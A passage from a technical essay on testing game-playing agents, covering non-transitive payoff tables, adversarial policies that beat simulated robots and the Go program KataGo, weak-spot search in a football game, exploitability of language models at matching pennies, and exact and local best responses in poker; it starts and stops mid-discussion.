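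The paper's own random model raises a further doubt. In it, each agent has a random strength and each pair has a random matchup effect, which is no smaller on average for strong agents than for weak ones. The resulting table still has the spinning-top shape. Most agents have middling strength, and cycles form most easily among agents with many close rivals. A narrow top can therefore appear just because the sample contains few very strong agents.

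The same doubt applies to the evidence from human games. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) collected over a billion games from Lichess and another chess server. They sampled 120,000 Lichess games per month from 2013 to 2021, at most about 13 million in total, and built payoff matrices from the results and the players' ratings. Cluster sizes and the number of three-way loops both peaked at ratings of around 1300 to 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in Chinese chess, with the most loops at average win rates between 40% and 60%.

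Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles make it hard for players to improve beyond the middle ratings, since learning to beat one style may leave them open to another. But cycling peaks at the ratings with the most players, as it would in the random model without any such effect. A better test would compare equally large groups with the same spread of strength at several rating levels. Even then, a table based on ratings would average over many people's styles, so it could miss an individual who regularly beats one much stronger opponent.

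### Whether the KataGo loop refutes the claim

Wang and colleagues present their attack as evidence against the spinning-top claim. If Go became more transitive with skill, results involving a program as strong as KataGo should contain few cycles. An obvious exception is that the attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

The loop is incompatible with the simplest form of the claim, in which strategies fall into layers and every member of a higher layer beats every member of a lower one. The attacker beats KataGo, amateurs beat the attacker, and KataGo beats the amateurs, so none of them can be in a lower layer than the others. The professionals, who come between the amateurs and KataGo, must be in the same layer too. That layer would cover most of the range of human skill, which makes it useless as a measure of strength.

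Czarnecki and colleagues claim a looser structure for real games than such strict layers. A higher cluster only has to do at least as well as a lower one when each side chooses its best mix of members, so a weak individual can beat a strong one. A future program that beat KataGo, the amateurs and the attacker would form its own cluster, and the KataGo loop would move down to a lower one. The spinning top could still be narrow at its upper end, well above KataGo.

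With that defence, the claim holds but loses most of its practical value, because nobody can tell from a program's rating whether it has reached the narrow part.

The attacker also differs from the strategies that Czarnecki and colleagues sampled in their board games. Those strategies tried to win or lose in general, and none was trained to beat a particular opponent. AlphaStar's league included agents trained to find faults in others, and Czarnecki and colleagues report that cycles started to emerge there as those agents joined. They also warn that training against a chosen opponent can produce very weak strategies that still beat it, and they mention the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five. Cycles may be rare among strong players who all try to play well against everyone, but the evidence gives little reason to expect that a strong player is safe from someone who prepares only for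 that player.

### The average opponent and the worst one

An agent can look excellent if the tester averages its row of a payoff matrix, but badly flawed if the tester takes the lowest value in that row. In 2023, Marc Lanctot and colleagues built a benchmark around this difference, using repeated rock-paper-scissors. An agent plays matches of 1,000 rounds against each of 43 programs, most of them from past programming competitions, and both sides can look for patterns in the other's earlier moves. The benchmark records the agent's average winnings over all 43 opponents and its loss to the opponent that beats it by the most.

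An agent that chooses at random scores about 0 on both measures, average result and worst result. Suppose another agent spots patterns well enough to win 300 points a match from 42 of the programs but loses 600 to the last, which has learned to predict it. Its average is (42 × 300 − 600) / 43, or about 279 points, far above the random agent's. Its worst result, the loss of 600, is one the random agent would almost never suffer. Several learning methods, including one based on a language model, did well against many of the programs but lost to the best ones.

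The average result is a reasonable guide if future opponents will resemble the 43 programs, while the worst result is more relevant if an opponent can study the agent first. The worst result needs confirming on fresh games, because the lowest of 43 results may be low partly by chance.

Even an agent's worst result can greatly understate its weaknesses, because a table reveals a weakness only if some player in the pool already exploits it. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for Nash averaging with the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". For example, the Go program KataGo had beaten two others, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, and people later used the encirclement plan against all three. The programs shared the weakness, but none of them played in a way that exposed it in the others, so even a complete table of their results with thousands of games in each cell would not have revealed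 it. Adding more programs trained in the same way would probably not have helped either, because exposing the weakness required a player that nobody had yet tried to build.

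## Opponents trained to beat one agent

A tester without a suspicious opponent to study can make one by training a new program against the agent alone. Researchers call the new program an adversarial policy and the agent its victim. The adversarial policy makes only legal moves, and the victim's policy stays fixed throughout. Training an opponent has practical advantages over searching old results for odd records, because the tester controls the playing conditions, can run thousands of new games, and knows what the opponent was trained to do.

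A fixed victim also makes training simpler. Unlike an opponent that adapts, it responds to each situation with the same probabilities every time. The attacker can therefore treat it as part of the environment and use standard single-agent training methods to search for a policy that beats it.

### Simulated robot contests

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers to beat programs that controlled simulated robots. Other researchers had trained these victims by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Each attacker trained for only 20 million and was rewarded only at the end of each game, based on the result. The attackers had no access to the victims' networks and could learn about the victims only from how they acted.

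In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games against the runner. A blocker trained to beat this runner won 86% without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The researchers also tested a blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all, to check whether any strange behaviour would confuse the runner. Both won less than 1% of games, so the runner coped well with behaviour that was merely unfamiliar. The evidence for this was weaker in a penalty shootout, where such opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time.

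A second test hid the opponent's position from the runner, which instead saw a typical starting position throughout the game. This raised the normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but against the attacker, the runner won 99% of games. The attacker had therefore been winning because of what the runner saw, and rarely by getting in its way.

The method worked less well elsewhere. In sumo wrestling between human-shaped robots, where falling over loses the game, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The attackers beat two other victims in only 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents did. Gleave and colleagues also counted a fall before any contact as a loss, although it had been a tie when the victims trained.

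Attackers did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. The researchers suggest that the victims in this game were harder to confuse because they observed only 15 numbers for the opponent's joints, versus 24 for the human-shaped robots. But the two kinds of robot also differ in other ways, including how easily they fall over, so the comparison is weak evidence for this explanation.

### Training an attacker for KataGo

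Several of the same researchers also attacked KataGo, a far stronger victim that could search before it moved. Wang and colleagues allowed themselves to enter any position into KataGo's network and read its outputs, but not to use its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access, even if the developer keeps the weights secret.

The attacker's training adapted KataGo's own method. In self-play, a program learns from both sides' moves. The attacker learned only from positions where it was its own turn, because imitating KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. Starting from a random network also made the attacker more likely to find unusual plans than to become an ordinary strong player. Its small network needed about 1/48 as much computation per position as the largest KataGo network in the experiment.

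The search also needed changing. At its own turn, the attacker's search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

*V*(*c*) + α × *P*(*c*) × √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*(*c*)).

*V*(*c*) is the average estimated result of the positions already examined after move *c*, and *P*(*c*) is the probability that the attacker's network gives to that move. *N* is the number of positions examined from the current one onwards, *n*(*c*) is the number examined after move *c*, and α is a constant. The second term is large for moves that look promising but that the search has barely examined. KataGo's search uses essentially the same rule.

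On the opponent's turn, an ordinary search assumes that the opponent will also choose moves that are good for itself. The attacker's search instead picks a reply at random according to the move probabilities from KataGo's network. Its counts and averages exclude positions where it is KataGo's turn, unless the game has ended there.

Suppose a trap wins if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo answers it correctly. An ordinary search finds the correct answer and rejects the trap. But if KataGo's network would ignore the trap 95% of the time, the attacker's search gives the trap about a 95% chance of winning. The attacker can therefore exploit blunders that a sound player would never count on.

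This model of the victim is exact only when KataGo plays without search. A more accurate version runs a complete KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns, but this multiplies the attacker's computation by the number of visits KataGo makes. The team therefore trained with the faster version and used the more accurate one only for tests.

An attacker starting as a random network would have lost every game to the full-strength KataGo and learned slowly. The team therefore used a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers published networks from throughout its training, so the attacker could start against an early one and move to the next when it won more than half its games. The longer of the two curricula had 28 stages. The first 11 used successively later networks without search, and the rest used the latest network searching with 2 visits, then 4, and eventually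 131,072. From 2 visits onwards, the attacker had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

### The passing and encircling attackers

The passing attacker wins when KataGo passes too early. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its final move, its predicted margin of victory averaged about 135 points, but it was one move from losing by 86. Training this attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

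The passing attacker's win rate drops sharply as KataGo searches more. At 8 visits, it fell to 15% when the attacker used its low-compute model of KataGo and 88% when it used the accurate one. At 16 visits, the attacker won only 8% of games even with the accurate model.

The team trained the second attacker, which uses the encirclement plan, against a version of KataGo that they had blocked from passing early. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The figures below are from games against KataGo with its normal passing behaviour, so the second attacker did not rely on a side effect of the block.

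| Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | No search | 1,048 | 99.9% | 99.5% to 100% |
| Encircling | No search | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
| Encircling | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1% to 98.2% |
| Encircling | 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| Encircling | 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58% to 84% |

The intervals in the last two rows are wide, but even their lower ends are above 50%. The attacker used only 600 visits per move in all the encircling games, and more visits did not help it.

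One game against KataGo at 1,600 visits shows how the attacker's plan works. The attacker's opening moves were so poor that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker started a small group that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played close to the edges, which gave KataGo the centre and probably made KataGo more likely to ignore later moves there. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded KataGo's stones. KataGo could have saved them with a simple move at any time until move 189, and the team's Go expert thought even someone who had played for a few months might have found it.

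The outcome of each game depends almost entirely on the capture. The team's page *Cyclic attack* shows ten sample games at 4,096 visits. The attacker won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. An opponent that was simply a little better than KataGo would be unlikely to lose so heavily. Because the page shows only selected games, its 80% win rate is not a useful estimate of how often the attacker wins.

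The attacker also lost games it could have won. It lost nine of its 50 games at one million visits, and Pelrine found that it had held a winning position in five of them before making a mistake because it wrongly predicted KataGo's reply. When the researchers gave it the more accurate model in those five positions, it found the right move every time, although one position took 100,000 simulated visits. If it had won all five games, its win rate would have been 92%, so the recorded 82% probably understates how vulnerable KataGo was at that setting.

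### Distinguishing an exploit from better play

A program can beat KataGo by being better at Go, without exploiting any particular weakness. Training KataGo for longer, or letting it search more deeply than its opponent, would produce such a program. Wang and colleagues therefore reported how much compute the attacker used in training and play alongside its win rate. The attacker was trained with 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, so it probably didn't become the stronger player overall, though a more efficient training method could in principle produce a stronger player with less compute.

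Their second requirement was a loop like the one in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. The attacker being stronger overall can't explain such a loop, however much compute went into training it.

As a further check, KataGo also played simple scripted opponents. One script played random moves as near as possible to the edge of the board. It won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, and every game against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. None of the scripts did well once KataGo had 4 visits or could not pass early. The passing weakness was crude enough for near-random play to expose it in the raw network, but finding the encirclement plan required learning. A tester should try such scripts first, because they take almost no effort or computing power.

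#### How well the games support the loop

The evidence that an amateur can beat the attackers comes from only a few controlled games. Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, played each attacker twice, once with each colour. According to *Human games*, he beat the encircling attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing attacker by 253.5 and 314.5.

Two wins in two games are consistent with a true win rate as low as 16%, at 95% confidence. The large margins make luck a less plausible explanation, especially against the passing attacker. But Wang knew how the attackers had been trained, and he was not a randomly selected novice.

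The encircling attacker's month of public games on KGS is much better evidence. The attacker played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. Some of its opponents were bots that lost to the encirclement, so its rank may overstate its strength against people. JBXKata005, the customised KataGo that Pelrine beat, was ranked 9 dan on the same server, 25 ranks higher. With a gap that large, KataGo almost certainly beats the players who beat the attacker.

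In all these games, the attacker's search predicted its human opponents' moves with KataGo's network, so it often prepared for replies that a person would not make. The team doubts that a better model of human play would have changed the results, since the attack also worked poorly against some other KataGo networks, but nobody tested this directly. An attacker with such a model might rank higher than 17 kyu, which would weaken the claim that it has almost no general skill. It would not affect the loop, because the same program lost to novices and beat KataGo.

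KataGo's blunders were obvious and Pelrine could repeat the plan, so the case for an exploit doesn't depend on the loop alone. The loop would matter more in a less familiar game, where testers can't easily recognise a blunder, and they should plan for far more than two games.

### Searching for losing situations

Training an attacker can take a lot of computation, and it usually finds only one plan at a time. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduced MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations in which an agent plays badly. Its test case was TiZero, a program that controls a team in an 11-a-side football video game.

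MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas according to the position of the ball. For each area it stores the worst situation found so far for TiZero, and it does this separately for each of several reference policies, which are other programs for the same game. The search then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a stored situation.
2. It changes the situation slightly, for instance by moving the ball or some players.
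3. It estimates TiZero's regret, which is how much better the reference policy does than TiZero from that situation.
4. It keeps the new situation if the regret is higher than that of the one already stored for the same area.

Regret is more useful here than TiZero's score alone. A team that starts with the other side about to shoot into an empty goal will usually concede, however well it plays, but regret is high only if another policy would have done better. The choice of reference policies matters because a mistake they all share with TiZero produces no regret.

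The search produces a map of weak spots across the pitch. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) includes examples in which TiZero gets caught offside. Such a map can show developers several faults at once, and they can make it without training an attacker.

But a bad situation is exploitable only if an opponent can bring it about. The search can place the players anywhere the game allows at the start, including arrangements that might never arise in a match. Wang and colleagues raise a similar objection to another attack on KataGo, in which researchers added two stones to the board and KataGo then played badly at fewer than 50 visits. In the altered record, KataGo had just chosen a poor move, which no opponent can force it to do. A tester who finds a weak spot through the search still has to train or instruct an opponent to reach it from a normal start.

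The same caution applies to attacks that change the rules. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied an attacker that could remove some of a poker agent's legal actions before each decision. In a version of Leduc poker, one agent's average result fell from −0.13 to −1.89 under attack. Removing actions at random lowered it to −0.89, so a large part of the damage came from having fewer choices. The experiment is a reasonable test of how an agent copes with unexpected restrictions, but no player in a normal game can remove an opponent's actions this way.

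### Attackers in cooperative games

An attacker in a zero-sum game helps itself by hurting the victim, but in a cooperative game the players share a reward, and an attacker that tries to minimise it can just refuse to cooperate. Suppose two partners each choose left or right and score 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't, but one partner can also press a button that takes a point from both. An attacker with the button will always press it. No change in the other player's policy could prevent the loss, so the attack doesn't reveal a weakness in that policy.

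Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, require the attacker to play sensibly. Its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that a partner might have:

minimise the victim's score, provided that the attacker's policy is a best response to some partner.

Pressing the button fails this test because it is not the best choice with any partner. Always choosing left passes because it is the best choice with a partner who does the same. The attacker may therefore choose left against a victim that always chooses right, and the victim can learn something useful from the failure. In zero-sum games the extra condition changes nothing, because the policy that hurts the victim most is already a best response to the victim.

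To train such an attacker, the method adds a third program called a manipulator. The attacker trains only to score well with the manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its play so that the habits the attacker learns will work badly with the victim. The manipulator does this by calculating how changing its play would alter the attacker's next training step. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and test the attacker with the victim.

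This approach was tested in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup in a small kitchen. The victim scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the attacker. The victim had learned to expect both cooks to move clockwise around each other, but the attacker moved anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. Moving anticlockwise works well with a partner who does the same, so the victim's failure was a real weakness.

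However, the method is not dependable. Lauffer and colleagues compared three attacks on the same fixed victims in a second game, where two players collect coloured coins and score only when their coins match. The first attack minimised the score, and the second did the same with a sensible attacker. The third used a sensible attacker that maximised regret, which is the gap between the victim's score and that of another partner who had learned to work with the attacker.

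| How the victim trained | Score at the end of training | Simple attack | Sensible attack, lowest score | Sensible attack, highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a sensible attacker | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a regret-maximising sensible attacker | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The simple attack reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins. The second attack barely affected the self-play victim, so a tester might have called that victim robust, but the third attack found a serious weakness in it. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that training always produces a sensible attacker, so a tester should still watch the games for sabotage.

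### Language models and other recent targets

An attacker doesn't have to be a neural network. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested language models on matching pennies, where two players each choose one of two options. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The prizes were unequal, so perfect play usually meant choosing at random but favoring one option.

For each prompt, the study used half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's best option, then measured the opponent's winnings on the other half, so that luck in the choice would not inflate the result. The table gives the opponent's gain as a percentage of what it would win against perfect play, with 95% intervals. In one condition, the models could also use a tool for making random choices.

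| Model | Gain without the random tool | Gain with the random tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) |

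Without the tool, the fitted opponent made a clear profit against all six models. With it, the profits fell sharply, which suggests that much of the weakness came from the models' difficulty choosing at random. This analysis was planned after the replies were in, so it needs repeating on new data. The opponent was much simpler than those trained for Go. It chose one fixed option for each prompt and did not have to plan several moves ahead.

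*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks on models that continue a board game by predicting the next move. The attacker plays only legal moves and tries to make the model reply with an illegal one. One version chooses the move after which the model gives the highest probability to illegal replies. Another chooses the move after which a separate program makes the largest error when inferring the board position from the model's internal state. A third plays the move to which the model gives the lowest probability, which leads to unfamiliar positions without aiming at any particular error. Random legal moves serve as a baseline, much like the random robots in the experiments of Gleave and colleagues. Because an illegal reply is an unambiguous failure, the test doesn't need an expert to identify blunders, but it can't detect a model that plays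 legally but badly.

A single attacker can also learn to exploit many victims. *AlphaExploitem* describes a poker agent that reads earlier hands and adjusts to its opponent's habits during the match. In two small poker games, the agent won considerably more from deliberately flawed opponents while staying competitive against equilibrium play. Such an agent could check many victims for common faults without being retrained for each one, but it may miss an unusual weakness that an attacker trained against that victim alone would find.

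### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack shows only that one method, with one budget, found no weakness. In the coin game, the self-play victim still scored 0.96 against one attack but only 0.16 against another. Both attackers had to play sensibly, and they differed mainly in their objectives.

The training budget can matter just as much. The encircling attacker won 65% of games against the protected KataGo at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days of training, and 94% after 1,206. Training the passing attacker took only 20.4 GPU-days, less than 1% of what the encircling attacker eventually used. If the team had given the encircling attacker no more training than the passing attacker, they would probably have concluded that blocking early passes had made KataGo safe.

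The network an attacker starts from can also determine which weakness it finds. In a separate run, the team started an attacker from an early KataGo network instead of a random one. The attacker found a different way to beat the protected KataGo: it used standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones. KataGo would normally pass in such a position, but the protection forced it to move. This attacker lost to the unprotected version.

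Sometimes an attack fails because the attacker never learned to carry out its plan in the setting tested. The encircling attacker wins only on boards of at least 12×12, where it manages to build a ring. Only 11% of its training games were on smaller boards. Its losses there are weak evidence that KataGo is safe on small boards, because an attacker trained only on those boards might find a different attack.

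A report of a failed attack is therefore useful only if it gives at least the following details:

- the victim's exact version, settings and visits
- what access the attacker had to the victim
- the attacker's objective, starting point and training computation
- the number of separate training runs and test games
- whether the attacker was still improving when training stopped

With these details, a negative result can support a limited claim, for example that five runs of a given method, each using 2,000 GPU-days, did not produce an attacker that won more than 1% of its games. The claim is better supported if the same method, with the same amount of compute, has already found a known weakness in a similar agent. For a new attack on Go programs, the KataGo network from 2022 would be a suitable test. If the new method can't find a way to beat that network, its failure against another program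 is very little evidence that the other program is hard to exploit.

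## Measuring the worst possible opponent

A trained attacker may miss the plan that would hurt an agent most. In a small game, testers can calculate that plan, called the best response, exactly. In larger games, they have to approximate it.

### A best response worked out by hand

Kuhn poker uses three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player either passes or bets one more chip. If the first player passes, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

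Poker players use the word "nit" for someone who risks money only on very strong cards. The nit in this example bets and calls with the king, and passes or folds with anything else. The opponent can't see the nit's card, so the best response is the action with the highest average over the two cards the nit might hold. If the opponent acts first, the averages are:

| Opponent's card | Bet | Pass, then fold to a bet | Better choice |
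|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5 | −1 | Bet |
| Queen | (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5 | (1 − 1) / 2 = 0 | Pass |
| King | +1 | +1 | Either |

A bet with the jack wins one chip when the nit folds the queen and loses two when the nit calls with the king. The best choices for the jack, queen and king average (−0.5 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.167 chips a hand.

If the nit acts first, its move gives away information about its card. It bets only with the king, so the opponent folds to a bet. If the nit passes, an opponent with the jack knows that the nit has the queen and can bet to make it fold the better card. The opponent now averages 0 with the jack, 0 with the queen and +1 with the king, or 0.333 a hand overall.

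The best response wins an average of 0.25 chips a hand against the nit over both seats, and *AlphaExploitem* gives the same figure. Perfect play averages zero over the two seats, so 0.25 is also the nit's exploitability. The nit's results against ordinary opponents, calculated in the same way, show little sign of this weakness.

| Opponent | Nit's average winnings per hand |
|---|---|
| Bets only with the king but rarely folds | +0.29 |
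| Chooses at random | +0.04 |
| Always bets and calls | 0 |
| Never bets or calls | 0 |
| Plays a Nash equilibrium | 0 |
| Bluffs with the jack, calls with the queen | −0.08 |
| Best response | −0.25 |

The nit finishes slightly ahead across the first six opponents. It breaks even against perfect play, because an equilibrium player bluffs just often enough that calling with a queen gains nothing on average, so the nit loses nothing by always folding it. Only an opponent who bluffs more than that can profit from those folds.

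### Exact best responses in limit poker

Kuhn poker has 12 situations in which a player must decide. Two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix every bet size, has about 10^14 (Lisý and Bowling, 2016, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*). Calculating the worst possible opponent directly in hold'em would mean going through every combination of cards and bets, which would take years.

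In 2011, Michael Johanson and colleagues at the University of Alberta found a much faster way to compute the same exact answer. Their method follows only the bets and the shared cards, which both players can see. For each sequence of these, it keeps one list of all the hands the agent might hold, with their probabilities, and updates the whole list at once. It also treats deals that differ only in their suits as one case. Computing one best response took about 76 days of processor time, or roughly a day on a cluster.

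Researchers could now check whether the programs that won competitions were also the hardest to exploit. In one limit event of the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, Rockhopper came first, GGValuta second and Hyperborean third. A best response would have won about 30 big blinds per hundred hands from Rockhopper, 24 from GGValuta and 14 from Hyperborean, so the higher a program finished, the more exploitable it was. Three programs are too few to conclude that winners are generally more exploitable, but the result shows that tournament rank can't substitute for measuring exploitability directly.

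Johanson's team also found that more training could make a program easier to exploit. Poker programs of that period solved an abstraction, a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical. The longer a program trained, the less exploitable it became in the simplified game, but its exploitability in real poker fell at first and then rose because the program was fitting details of the simplification.

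In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues essentially solved two-player limit hold'em without such an abstraction. Their program, Cepheus, took more than 900 processor-years to compute and occupies 11 terabytes. A best response wins just under 0.1 big blinds per hundred hands from it. Someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds a hand, that player would have a 5% chance of finishing more than 0.105 big blinds per hundred hands ahead by luck alone. Even the worst possible opponent would therefore win too little, on average, to reveal the weakness in a lifetime of play.

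### Local best response in no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em allows so many bet sizes that it has over 10^160 decision points, far beyond an exact calculation. Lisý and Bowling therefore devised local best response, which plays ordinary hands against a program while reading the program's strategy. It makes each decision as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it gives equal probability to every pair of private cards the program could hold. These probabilities are called the program's range.
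2. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of every pair by the chance that the program would act that way with those cards, then rescales the total to 1. This is the reasoning that identified the queen in Kuhn poker.
3. On its own turn, it calculates its chance *w* of winning if both players only check or call from then on.
4. It works out the value of calling and of each bet it is willing to consider.
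5. It picks the action with the highest value, or folds if no value is above zero.

If calling costs *c* chips, the values are

call: *w* × pot − (1 − *w*) × *c*

bet *a* more: *f* × pot + (1 − *f*) × [*w*′ × (pot + *a*) − (1 − *w*′) × (*c* + *a*)],

where *f* is the chance that the program folds to the bet and *w*′ is the chance of beating the hands that don't fold. Suppose the pot is 10 chips, there is nothing to call and *w* is 40%. Checking is worth 4 chips. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold 60% of the time, and local best response beats the remaining hands 20% of the time, betting is worth 6 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4. It therefore bets, although its cards are probably worse.

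Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs, including the second- and third-placed ones from 2016. All four had solved abstractions that grouped hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. The table gives local best response's winnings in big blinds per hundred hands. In the versions limited to the last two betting rounds, local best response only checked or called in the earlier rounds.

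| Choices open to local best response | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 105 | 72 | 52 | 41 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 62 | 57 | 76 | 243 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 404 | 385 | 402 | 260 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 506 | 468 | 376 | 330 |

A player who folds every hand loses 75 big blinds per hundred hands. Even after allowing for sampling error, every program in the test could be made to lose at least 318, more than four times as much. All of them were therefore very far from perfect play, yet less than 2.4 big blinds per hundred hands had separated the top three programs of 2016 in their matches against one another.

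Most of the losses came from grouping hands. The programs had almost always prepared for pot-sized and all-in bets, so unfamiliar bets can't explain the losses in the third row. A program that groups hands plays some of them as if they were stronger or weaker than they are, and local best response exploits these errors because it evaluates its own cards exactly.

The second row shows that local best response can understate how exploitable a program is. When it could bet from the start, it won only a fifth to an eighth as much from three of the programs as when it had to wait. It looks only one action ahead, so it placed large bets before it had learned much about the program's cards, or made the program fold when the pot would have grown. A tester who ran only that version would have concluded that both Hyperborean programs might be less exploitable than a player that always folds.

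Local best response won less from Act1 than from Slumbot, although Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition. This resembles the mismatch in limit poker, but the evidence is weaker because the method may have found a smaller share of what a best response would win from Act1.

### Results against later no-limit programs

DeepStack's developers ran the same test on their program, which beat professionals in 2016. Every version of local best response they tried lost more than 35 big blinds per hundred hands. Local best response also lost heavily to ReBeL, which Facebook researchers published in 2020. Both programs work out much of their strategy during the hand and do not group cards as older programs did, so they lack the weakness that local best response exploits best.

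These results are much better than those of the 2016 competition programs, but they don't mean that DeepStack and ReBeL are nearly unexploitable. Lisý and Bowling had already tested a program that kept every hand separate but used only four actions: fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. Limited to the same four actions, local best response lost 54 big blinds per hundred hands to it, while an exact best response would have won 9. With 56 bet sizes, local best response won 240, so the first test alone would have missed a large weakness.

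The range of bet sizes available to local best response can also change its results against other programs. Timbers and colleagues cite tests against one fixed policy in which it went from losing 87 big blinds per hundred hands to winning 5, depending only on which bets it could make.

### Learning the response

Timbers and colleagues replaced the one-step look-ahead and the poker formula with a search guided by a neural network, so their approximate best response doesn't need a hand-written rule for each game. It trains against a fixed agent and predicts that agent's moves using the agent's policy, much as Wang's attackers did against KataGo. In games with hidden cards, each simulation starts by drawing the agent's cards from their exact probabilities, given how the agent has played so far.

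The method also beat a copy of AlphaZero at Go. Wang and colleagues put its win rate at 90% when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy searched with 800 visits. They estimate that the copy with 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

Converting these win rates to a lower bound on exploitability makes them comparable with results from other games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the two sides take each colour equally often, perfect play by both sides averages zero. Exploitability is then at least 2*w* − 1, where *w* is the attacker's win rate. This bound is 0.80 without search and 0.30 with 800 visits, out of a maximum of 1. The encircling attacker's 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits gives 0.95. The 0.30 bound doesn't show that search removed most of the weakness, because a better attacker might have won more.

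In an earlier version of their study, Timbers and colleagues failed to beat chess agents that had trained for longer, but a best response may still beat them.

### Opponents who respond imperfectly

The worst possible opponent may also be one that nobody will ever meet. In 2014, Trevor Davis, Neil Burch and Michael Bowling argued that testers should instead measure an agent against opponents who respond to it in realistic ways. They described such an opponent by a response function, a rule that takes the agent's policy σ and returns the policy *f*(σ) that the opponent will use. The agent's strength is then

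strength = agent's average result against *f*(σ).

This is an ordinary match if *f* always returns the same policy, and the worst case if *f* returns the best response. Davis and colleagues studied the cases in between. In Leduc poker, they used opponents that learned through a limited amount of search against the agent, and showed how to train agents to do well against such opponents.

The Kuhn nit shows why such a measure is useful. Suppose an opponent starts by playing exactly like the nit and therefore breaks even. Betting the jack after the nit passes would earn the opponent 0.167 chips a hand, and also betting the jack when acting first would earn the remaining 0.083. The second bluff is harder to discover because it still loses half a chip on average, although passing would lose a whole one. A player who drops any plan that loses money will never find it. A casual learner may therefore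 win only 0.167 chips a hand from the nit, or nothing, even though the nit's exploitability is 0.25.

Local best response is an unrealistic opponent in another way, because it reads the program's probabilities for all 1,326 possible pairs of cards, which nobody at a poker table can do. Its winnings show how much someone with a copy of Slumbot could win from it, but they are a much poorer guide to what a player without a copy would win in an evening.

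The reply to Davis and colleagues is that only the worst case gives a guarantee. If a best response can win no more than 0.1 big blinds per hundred hands, no opponent can average more, even one using a method nobody has invented yet. A response function doesn't guarantee this, because the tester has to guess how future opponents will learn. Before 2022, a tester could reasonably have guessed that KataGo's opponents would be strong human players, but the encirclement plan changed what a realistic opponent could do.

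The guarantee is therefore worth having when opponents can obtain a copy of the agent or learn from someone who did, but testers usually can't get it in large games. Every result from a trained attacker is in effect a response-function result, where the training method and budget define *f*. Reporting the budget makes the result useful under either view.

### Winnings as a share of the maximum

Exact best responses, where available, also show how much of a weakness an ordinary opponent exploits. *AlphaExploitem* lists how much an equilibrium player wins from each of seven flawed Kuhn poker players and how much a best response would win.

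| Flawed player | Equilibrium player wins | Best response wins | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bets or calls | 0.144 | 1.000 | 14% |
| Bluffs with the jack but never leads with the king | 0.036 | 0.417 | 9% |
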